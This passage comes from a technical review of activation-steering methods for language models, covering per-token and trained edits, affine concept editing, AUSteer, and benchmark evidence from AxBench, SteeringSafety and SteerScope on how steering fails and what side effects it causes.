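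Editing fewer tokens also does less damage. On a short set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 97% to 79% with the four-token vector and to 7% with one that edits every token. The method is weaker on long inputs. When inputs averaged about 1,000 tokens, the steering score in Gemma 2 2B was 0.39 for the four-token vector, 0.70 for the every-token vector and 1.03 for prompting. In Qwen2.5-32B, the four-token vector scored 1.08, compared with 0.90 for the every-token vector and 1.47 for prompting.

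The paper reports that the best direction for editing only the prompt differs from the best one for editing the whole text, so these vectors have to be trained for the positions where they will be applied. They can't be made by taking a difference in means and adding it to fewer tokens.

### Learning from what a prompt does

If prompting usually works better than editing hidden states, an edit might improve by imitating a prompt's effect. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran models on the same response with and without a steering prompt and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other to get the change the prompt makes at each token. The change was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, so a fixed steering vector, which makes the same change at every token, imitates it poorly.

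Their replacement calculates a strength for each token from the hidden state:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(h_i^{\top} w + b)\, z$$

Here $z$ is the direction of the edit, and $w$ and $b$ determine how strongly to apply it. Training adjusts all three so that the edited hidden states match those the prompt produces. LoRRA also trained towards hidden states that instructions produce, but it exaggerated the difference the instructions made and stored the change in the weights. Heyman and Vandeputte aim for a close match and discard examples where the prompt failed, so the edit can in principle become more reliable than the prompt.

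The best version edits every layer. The following scores are all for the same 500 AxBench concepts, from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

| Method | Layers edited | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | One | 0.322 |
| RePS vector | One | 0.892 |
| Fixed vector, trained to imitate a prompt | One | 0.903 |
| Fixed vectors, trained to imitate a prompt | All | 1.053 |
| Prompting | – | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | One network for many concepts | 1.091 |
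| Strength for each token, trained to imitate a prompt | All | 1.120 |

In July 2025, *On representation steering* reported that methods that edit hidden states still lagged behind prompting on AxBench. The method in the last row scores slightly higher than prompting on this model. In the 2B model, the same method scored 0.871 and prompting scored 0.731, but the edited answers were noticeably less relevant to the question. In the 9B model, most of the improvement over a RePS vector comes from editing all the layers, and a smaller part comes from the separate strengths.

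The method also worked on the traits evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each edit until its text was as coherent as the text from prompting, then measured how strongly it showed the trait, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained fixed vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
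| Trained strength for each token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained strength for each token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Although these traits are broad, training helps much more than it did on SteerEval. The requirement for coherent text probably explains part of the gap. When the test allowed less coherent text, the difference-in-means vector's score in Qwen rose to 74.8, slightly above the trained fixed vector's 71.6. In the two Llama models, the trained vector kept a large lead. A computed vector can therefore match a trained one on a broad trait, but it may have to make the text less coherent to do so.

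Formatting instructions, such as writing in a set number of sections, are harder to imitate with an edit. With a prompt, Phi-3-mini followed them 72.5% of the time and Gemma 2 9B followed them 85.7% of the time, compared with 69.0% and 71.9% with the best edits. In Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, the best edits did better than the prompt. Some of these instructions contain a number, which a single trained direction cannot represent. Using the prompt and a one-layer edit together worked best. The four models then followed the instructions 83–93% of the time, compared with 62–86% with the prompt alone, but some wrote less coherent text.

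### Training only the strength

Most of these trained edits learn their direction and use dozens or hundreds of example responses. Contextual Linear Activation Steering (CLAS), from Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keeps a direction that comes from labelled prompts and trains only the strength:

$$h' = h + (c^{\top}h + c_0)\, d$$

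The direction $d$ is fixed, and gradient descent trains $c$ and $c_0$ at every layer using ten example responses. If $c$ is zero, the strength does not depend on the text and the method becomes ordinary steering.

Hsu and colleagues compared CLAS with LoRA, a version of ReFT and fixed-strength steering on tasks such as translating, writing C++ code and reasoning step by step, without telling the model what the task was. The table shows average accuracy over ten tasks, in percent:

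| Model | Fixed strength | ReFT | LoRA | CLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5 | 65.1 | 62.4 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 | 76.8 | 78.8 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 | 73.7 | 82.9 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1 | 84.9 | 77.9 | 88.4 |

CLAS did best in the three larger models and ReFT did best in the smallest. All the methods used the same ten written responses, but CLAS and fixed-strength steering also used up to 200 labelled prompts to find their directions. The fine-tuning methods therefore had less information, though the comparison is reasonable for someone with a limited budget because a label is much cheaper than a written response.

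The directions in the table come from a probing method called a Recursive Feature Machine. When the directions were plain differences in means instead, CLAS still raised average accuracy over all 11 tasks from 69.0% to 82.2% in Qwen and from 74.6% to 87.2% in the 70B model, but the gain in the 8B model was under two percentage points. Tuning took about three minutes per task in Qwen instead of an hour, because the program didn't have to generate responses at many strengths.

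Varying the strength helps on some tasks but not others. It made almost no difference to positive sentiment (87.5% against 86.0%) and was slightly worse for pompous vocabulary, but it raised accuracy from 42% to 76% on step-by-step reasoning and from 43% to 65% on translation. As on SteerEval, a constant push is enough for tone and style but not for behaviour that needs different changes at different points.

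As a control, Hsu and colleagues replaced $d$ with a random direction and trained the strength as before. Qwen then reached 72.4% over all 11 tasks, compared with 65.1% for the carefully chosen direction at a fixed strength. In the other three models, the random direction with a trained strength did worse than the chosen direction at a fixed strength, but far better than a random direction at a fixed strength. Training the strength can evidently make steering work even along a direction with no particular connection to the task, so successful steering with CLAS is weak evidence that the direction represents the concept.

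In detection tests, directions from labelled prompts identified the relevant concept with 93–97% accuracy, averaged over layers. Directions learned by LoRA and ReFT reached 68–74%, only slightly above the 66–68% for random directions. ReFT-r1 did much better on AxBench because its training includes the readings used for detection. When only a few written responses are available, a direction from labelled examples with a trained strength is the better choice for an operator who wants to both monitor and control a concept.

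## How steering fails and how the failure shows

### Too strong an edit

A larger steering coefficient usually strengthens the intended property, but past some point the text gets worse. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven kinds of question. Each kind became easier to recognise as the coefficient rose, but the score for fluency and format eventually fell. Accuracy can also rise and then fall. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-1B answered more commonsense and maths questions correctly as steering became stronger, until accuracy began to drop at the highest strength tested.

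Part of the explanation is simple geometry. Most language models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before a layer processes it. Leaving out some details, the layer receives

$$\frac{h + c\,v}{\|h + c\,v\|} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{v}{\|v\|} \quad \text{as } c \text{ grows}$$

Suppose two prompts give the hidden states (0, 3) and (0, −3), and $v$ is (1, 0). With a coefficient of 3, the rescaled states are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are still easy to tell apart. With a coefficient of 30, they are (0.995, 0.10) and (0.995, −0.10), so the layer receives almost the same input for both prompts.

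*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* shows the same effect in a real model, Llama 2. As the strength of a change to a single entry in one attention head's output rose to 100,000, the model's predictions converged to a fixed distribution over tokens. Changing a different entry led to a different distribution.

The amount of steering also depends on how many tokens are edited. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) introduces a method that edits each token with a set probability. In Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose steadily as the share of edited tokens grew. Editing fewer tokens may therefore help, but the best coefficient tended to rise as the share fell, which offsets some of the benefit. Most users still have to search for a coefficient, a practice that *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) calls ad hoc.

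Trained edits also fail this way. *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, an October 2026 paper, presents a test suite called SteerScope and reports that side effects generally grew with strength for every kind of adjustable edit, trained or computed. Most of the effective trained edits reduced relevance far more than fluency, so the first sign that an edit is too strong may be a well-written answer to a different question, with repetition and broken sentences coming later.

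Incoherent answers also tend to be less accurate. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), the least coherent answers from two Llama models were right 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for the most coherent. But the correlation between coherence and accuracy across individual answers was only about 0.3, so many coherent answers must have been wrong, and checking that a few steered replies sound normal can't replace testing their accuracy.

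### Inputs that move the wrong way

An edit can work on average and still push many individual inputs away from the target. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this for Contrastive Activation Addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they calculated the model's raw score for the wanted answer minus its raw score for the other answer, with the vector scaled by seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a line to these differences as a function of the coefficient. A negative slope means adding the vector makes the wanted answer less likely. On several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes.

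Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern in the same Llama model. Steering shifted the model the wrong way on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% on the best dataset to 50% on the worst. These counts include shifts too small to change the model's choice, so they don't mean that a third of its answers got worse.

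An average can hide disagreement between the pairs behind it. Suppose the positive answer differs from the negative one by (3, 0) on half the questions and by (−1, 0) on the rest. The average difference is (1, 0), which is the right direction for the first half and the wrong one for the second. Real differences don't reverse so neatly, but Braun and colleagues found that agreement between pairs does matter. They measured it as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector:

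$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \cos(d_k, v)$$

Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. The separation measure $d'$, which Hundia and colleagues later used to choose layers, also predicted both outcomes. Researchers can calculate agreement and $d'$ from the recorded hidden states before steering. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that many behaviours are too complicated for a single direction to approximate well.

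Rewriting the contrast pairs made little difference. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, with and without instructions, solved examples and a supplied answer. All of them worked on average, none was clearly best, and datasets that were hard to steer with one format were usually hard with the others. Changing the model may not help much either, since Tan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models' average slopes across datasets.

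The effect of steering also varies when prompts differ from the training prompts. Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. Vectors that worked on the original prompts mostly kept working, though less well on average, and transfer was less predictable in Qwen than in Llama. Transfer also tended to be weaker when the new prompt had already changed the unsteered model's behaviour. This is a problem for steering a model towards something it rarely does.

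Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, chose one coefficient per method on separate calibration questions and then kept it fixed, as an operator would. On questions about hallucination, Contrastive Activation Addition raised the score of Llama 2 7B Chat from 0.59 to 0.78. Giving the model a role lowered the steered score to 0.67, which removed much of the gain. The same change had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-7B, but the vector had achieved little in that model even without the role. A vector from principal component analysis failed even on the ordinary questions, where it reduced the Llama model's rate of wanted answers from 58% to 28%.

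Neither Tan's nor Braun's team counted how often trained edits steer the model the wrong way. Braun and colleagues expect their results to extend to BiPO, a vector trained on preferences, but haven't checked. SteerScope provides indirect evidence, because trained edits often worked less well when the prompts were in another language. To detect the problem, a user has to compare the model's behavior on each prompt with and without the edit and count how often it shifted the wrong way.

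### Ignoring how much is already there

A fixed vector moves every hidden state by the same amount, so a coefficient that leaves a rude reply still slightly rude can make an already polite one excessively polite.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, proposed a correction called affine concept editing (ACE). An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. Let $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ be the average hidden states with and without the property, and let $r = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, the usual difference in means. The edit is

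$$h' = h - \text{proj}_r(h) + \text{proj}_r(\mu^-) + \alpha\, r$$

where $\text{proj}_r(h)$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $r$. The second term removes the current amount of the property, and the third replaces it with the average amount in the negative examples. The last term then adds as much as the user wants. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the typical negative level, and setting it to 1 gives the typical positive level.

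Suppose the first entry of a hidden state measures politeness, rude texts average (1, 5) and polite texts average (4, 5). Then $r$ is (3, 0), and the two methods give:

| Edit | Rude input, (1, 2) | Polite input, (4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition, coefficient 1 | (4, 2) | (7, 7) |
| ACE, $\alpha = 1$ | (4, 2) | (4, 7) |
| ACE, $\alpha = 0$ | (1, 2) | (1, 7) |

Ordinary addition makes the polite input far more polite than a typical polite text. ACE gives both inputs the same level of politeness and does not change the second entry.

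The constant also corrects a problem with plain projection, which sets the reading to zero. Hidden states often lie far from zero, so this may be a value the model never normally produces. In one recurrent model, plain projection turned the output into nonsense, while ACE gave coherent text.

Marshall and colleagues tested ACE only on refusal, in ten models. With ordinary addition in Llama 3 8B, the probability of a refusal at a given coefficient depended heavily on whether the request was harmful. With ACE, it depended much less on this. Some of the other models remained hard to control with any method. The researchers note that ordinary addition may be preferable when the aim is just to nudge a model. An edit that gives every input the same level of a behaviour also removes differences that may be appropriate. For example, a reply to a bereaved customer should probably be gentler than one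 about opening hours.

Some trained edits, including REMEDI and single trained vectors, have the same problem. LoReFT can avoid it because, with one direction and $W = 0$, its formula reduces to the same form as ACE, except that training chooses the direction and the level. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues applied to the assistant direction, is another remedy.

### A vector for the wrong difference

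Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters, and the words "Yes" and "No" where those were the answers, but their vectors still worked better for some forms of the answer than for others. Steering had more effect when the wanted answer was B on one set of corrigibility questions, and when it was A on questions about whether the model knows it is a language model. In some datasets, this kind of bias explained a large part of the variation between questions.

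Tan and colleagues suspect that such vectors encode the answer format instead of the behaviour. Since the letters were balanced, it is also possible that the vector does encode the behaviour but later layers respond to it more readily when a particular letter is the right answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations. In either case, a good average score can depend on a detail of the test unrelated to the behaviour.

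The seven prompt formats give clearer evidence that a vector contains more than its intended concept. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from the same questions in different formats, and the cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors ranged from 0.86 down to 0.07, where the directions are almost unrelated. The formats still steered about equally well. Much of a vector can therefore come from the prompt format, and successful steering doesn't show that the vector's direction is the model's only or main representation of a behaviour.

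The simplest check is to change something that should be irrelevant, by swapping the letters or asking for a full sentence. If the effect disappears or reverses, the vector depends on the format. Contrast pairs that separate two properties can reduce a known confusion between them, but they don't protect against confusions nobody has thought of. Von Klinski and colleagues used such pairs to separate truth from obedience when they trained a new probe.

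Trained edits can also pick up the style or format of their target texts. Tan and colleagues didn't test trained edits for the letter bias. The closest evidence comes from von Klinski and colleagues, who tested detectors and found that a supervised classifier relied more on a misleading clue than a principal component did.

### Side effects on safety behaviour

Even a correctly identified direction can disturb other properties. If the model represents some other concept along a direction $w$, adding $c\,v$ changes the reading for that concept by

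$$w^\top (h + c\,v) - w^\top h = c\, w^\top v$$

Steering along one direction leaves the reading along another unchanged only if the two directions are at right angles. If both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.1, a coefficient of 20 shifts the other reading by 2. Some overlap is likely because concepts share dimensions, and a stronger edit makes the effects of that overlap larger.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured such effects across 18 datasets and nine aspects of safety, including bias, hallucination, social behaviour and moral judgement. They tested five kinds of computed vector or projection on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

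$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

where $P$ is the set of datasets that the edit was not meant to affect and $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$. Squaring stops opposite changes from cancelling. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, entanglement is 10. The measure also counts improvements, so a high value means that the model has changed, which isn't always harmful.

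Social behaviour, such as sycophancy and trying to prolong a conversation, was the most vulnerable, with scores falling by up to 76%. Edits meant to reduce hallucination moved one model's political opinions up to 25% to the right and another's up to 28% to the left. Reasoning barely changed, with average entanglement below 2%, so a user who checks only reasoning benchmarks could miss most of the damage. Ding and colleagues found damage to general abilities, but mainly from principal-component methods. Contrastive Activation Addition often had little effect on those abilities in the Llama models.

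The affine correction did not consistently reduce side effects. Siu and colleagues divided each edit's benefit by its entanglement. For hallucination and bias in three models, ACE had the better ratio in three of the six cases and Contrastive Activation Addition in the other three. The two methods used different training prompts and edited different tokens, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correction.

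A simple filter helped more. It discarded any combination of layer and coefficient that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than 0.1. For hallucination, removing this filter made steering more effective but often more than doubled the side effects.

They also tested conditional steering, which applies an edit only when the prompt's hidden states are similar enough to a reference vector. For hallucination, this was usually the most effective method and added only minor side effects. It worked poorly for bias because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions that the researchers used to set the condition, so the edit often switched on when it shouldn't have. Conditional steering also can't prevent damage on the prompts where the edit applies. One conditional edit against hallucination left Llama 3.1 8B more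 biased, worse at moral judgement and less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### The SteerScope results

*SteeringSafety* covers no trained edits, but SteerScope compares both families. It has 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. Except for full fine-tuning, which covers 20 concepts, the methods use the 500 AxBench concepts, with 72 new contrast pairs for each. Of its 15 measures, one scores how strongly replies express the concept and eleven cover side effects:

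- **Text and instructions:** fluency, relevance to the question, and compliance with exact instructions.
- **Abilities:** knowledge, language understanding and mathematics.
- **Safety and reliability:** truthfulness, two measures of social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and refusal of harmless ones.

The other three measure how well an edit transfers to new languages, how much training data it needs, and how much the result depends on the choice of examples.

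For each strength, the researchers calculated how much each of eleven side-effect measures had worsened as a share of its possible range, then averaged the results. No method that edits hidden states expressed the concept more strongly than prompting in either model without also causing larger side effects. The best of these methods was Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer edit, which sets a strength for each token. In the 9B model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, with an average side effect of 0.12.

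The all-layer edit can still express a concept more strongly than prompting, and an operator might accept the extra side effects to get that. The result also depends on how much each side effect matters, so the researchers recalculated the average with a million random sets of weights. When all sets of weights were equally likely, in over 99.8% of draws no other method beat prompting on both counts. When a few measures received most of the weight, the figure was 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model.

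The next table shows how the 9B model's scores change from those of the unsteered model on a subset of 50 concepts, with English prompts and with prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Each score is on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column is the share of the English improvement in the overall AxBench-style score that remains in the other languages.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Improvement kept |
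|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 95% |
| Strength for each token, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 96% |
| LoReFT | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.13 | 80% |
| RePS vector | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 76% |
| ReFT-r1 | 1.24 | 0.91 | 1.27 | 0.22 | 61% |
| Plainly trained vector | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.26 | – |
| Difference in means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 88% |
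| Difference in means, random labels | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | – |

Most of the trained edits lose more relevance than the difference in means does, but they also express the concept much more strongly. LoReFT loses about as much relevance as the difference in means and gains more than twice as much in concept expression. But the plainly trained vector, which also did badly on AxBench, is worse than the difference in means on every measure here.

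Outside English, the concept mostly still appears, but the side effects get worse. Of the 13 methods with a clear effect in the 2B model, 11 lost more relevance outside English than in it, and nine lost more fluency. The difference in means kept 46% of its improvement outside English, compared with 57% for RePS, 79% for LoReFT and 100% for prompting. An operator who has tested an edit only in English would still see the concept appear in other languages and could easily miss the drop in quality.

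Some weak edits slightly improved other abilities. In the 2B model, several raised accuracy on MMLU, and reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The direction wouldn't matter if any small disturbance had this effect, so the concept itself probably interacts with the tested knowledge. The methods ranked differently depending on which side effect was measured, and the ranking by refusals of harmless requests agreed especially poorly with most of the others. An operator therefore can't predict from a single average which side effects to expect.

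The difference in means reached a large share of its full effect with only a few examples, while the trained all-layer edit needed more data. Even with little data, however, the trained edit had a much larger effect. With 24 examples per concept, it raised the 9B model's overall score by 0.91, compared with 0.21 for the difference in means. In the 2B model, the gains were 0.63 and 0.03. The effect of the difference in means in that model also varied by about 0.04 between training sets, which is more than its average gain.

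Two choices may have made the computed vectors perform worse. All the single-layer edits used layer 20. Computed vectors usually work best near the middle of a model, and layer 20 is in the middle of the 9B model but about three quarters of the way through the 2B model. Each method also used one strength for all concepts in the language and data tests. Both choices also applied to the trained single-layer edits, but those can adapt to the layer during training.

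### Changing fewer entries

*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* takes a different approach to side effects, arguing that a steering vector changes thousands of entries in a hidden state when only some of them help. In one test on yes-or-no questions, Llama 2 7B was right 70.5% of the time without an edit and 73.7% with the best existing method applied to one attention head. Changing a single entry of that head's output raised accuracy to 74.5%, while changing some of the others made the answers worse. The best entry may owe part of its lead to luck, because the researchers tried many, but the experiment shows that entries in one vector can have opposite effects.

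Their method, AUSteer, chooses entries by counting. For each entry, it finds the share of contrast pairs in which the positive example has the larger value, $r^{+}$, and the share in which it has the smaller one, $r^{-}$. An entry that points the same way in nearly every pair gets a high score, even if the difference is small. The method then rescales the best entries, at most 100 of them:

$$x_i' = (1 + \gamma_i)\,x_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \begin{cases} \alpha\, r_i^{+} & \text{if } r_i^{+} > r_i^{-} \\ -\alpha\, r_i^{-} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

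If an entry is larger in 90 of 100 pairs and $\alpha$ is 0.5, its value rises by 45%. The size of the change depends on the input, because a large value changes more than a small one.

On five tests of commonsense and mathematics, AUSteer raised the average accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 78.2% to 84.0%, compared with 81.1% for Contrastive Activation Addition. Replacing AUSteer's input-dependent rescaling with a fixed vector on the same entries lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, and choosing the entries at random lowered it by 4.9. Selecting the right entries therefore mattered more than adapting to the input. People rated AUSteer's open-ended text about as highly as text from the best competing methods, or slightly higher.

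In SteerScope, AUSteer changed concept expression by only −0.01 in both models, and its side effects were close to zero. SteerScope used only ten entries, which may have been too few, but the formula suggests a more basic limit, since multiplying an entry only strengthens or weakens something the model is already computing. If the question is about soup and the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge, there may be almost nothing to multiply. This kind of edit seems better suited to improving answers on a familiar task than to introducing a concept the model would not otherwise mention.
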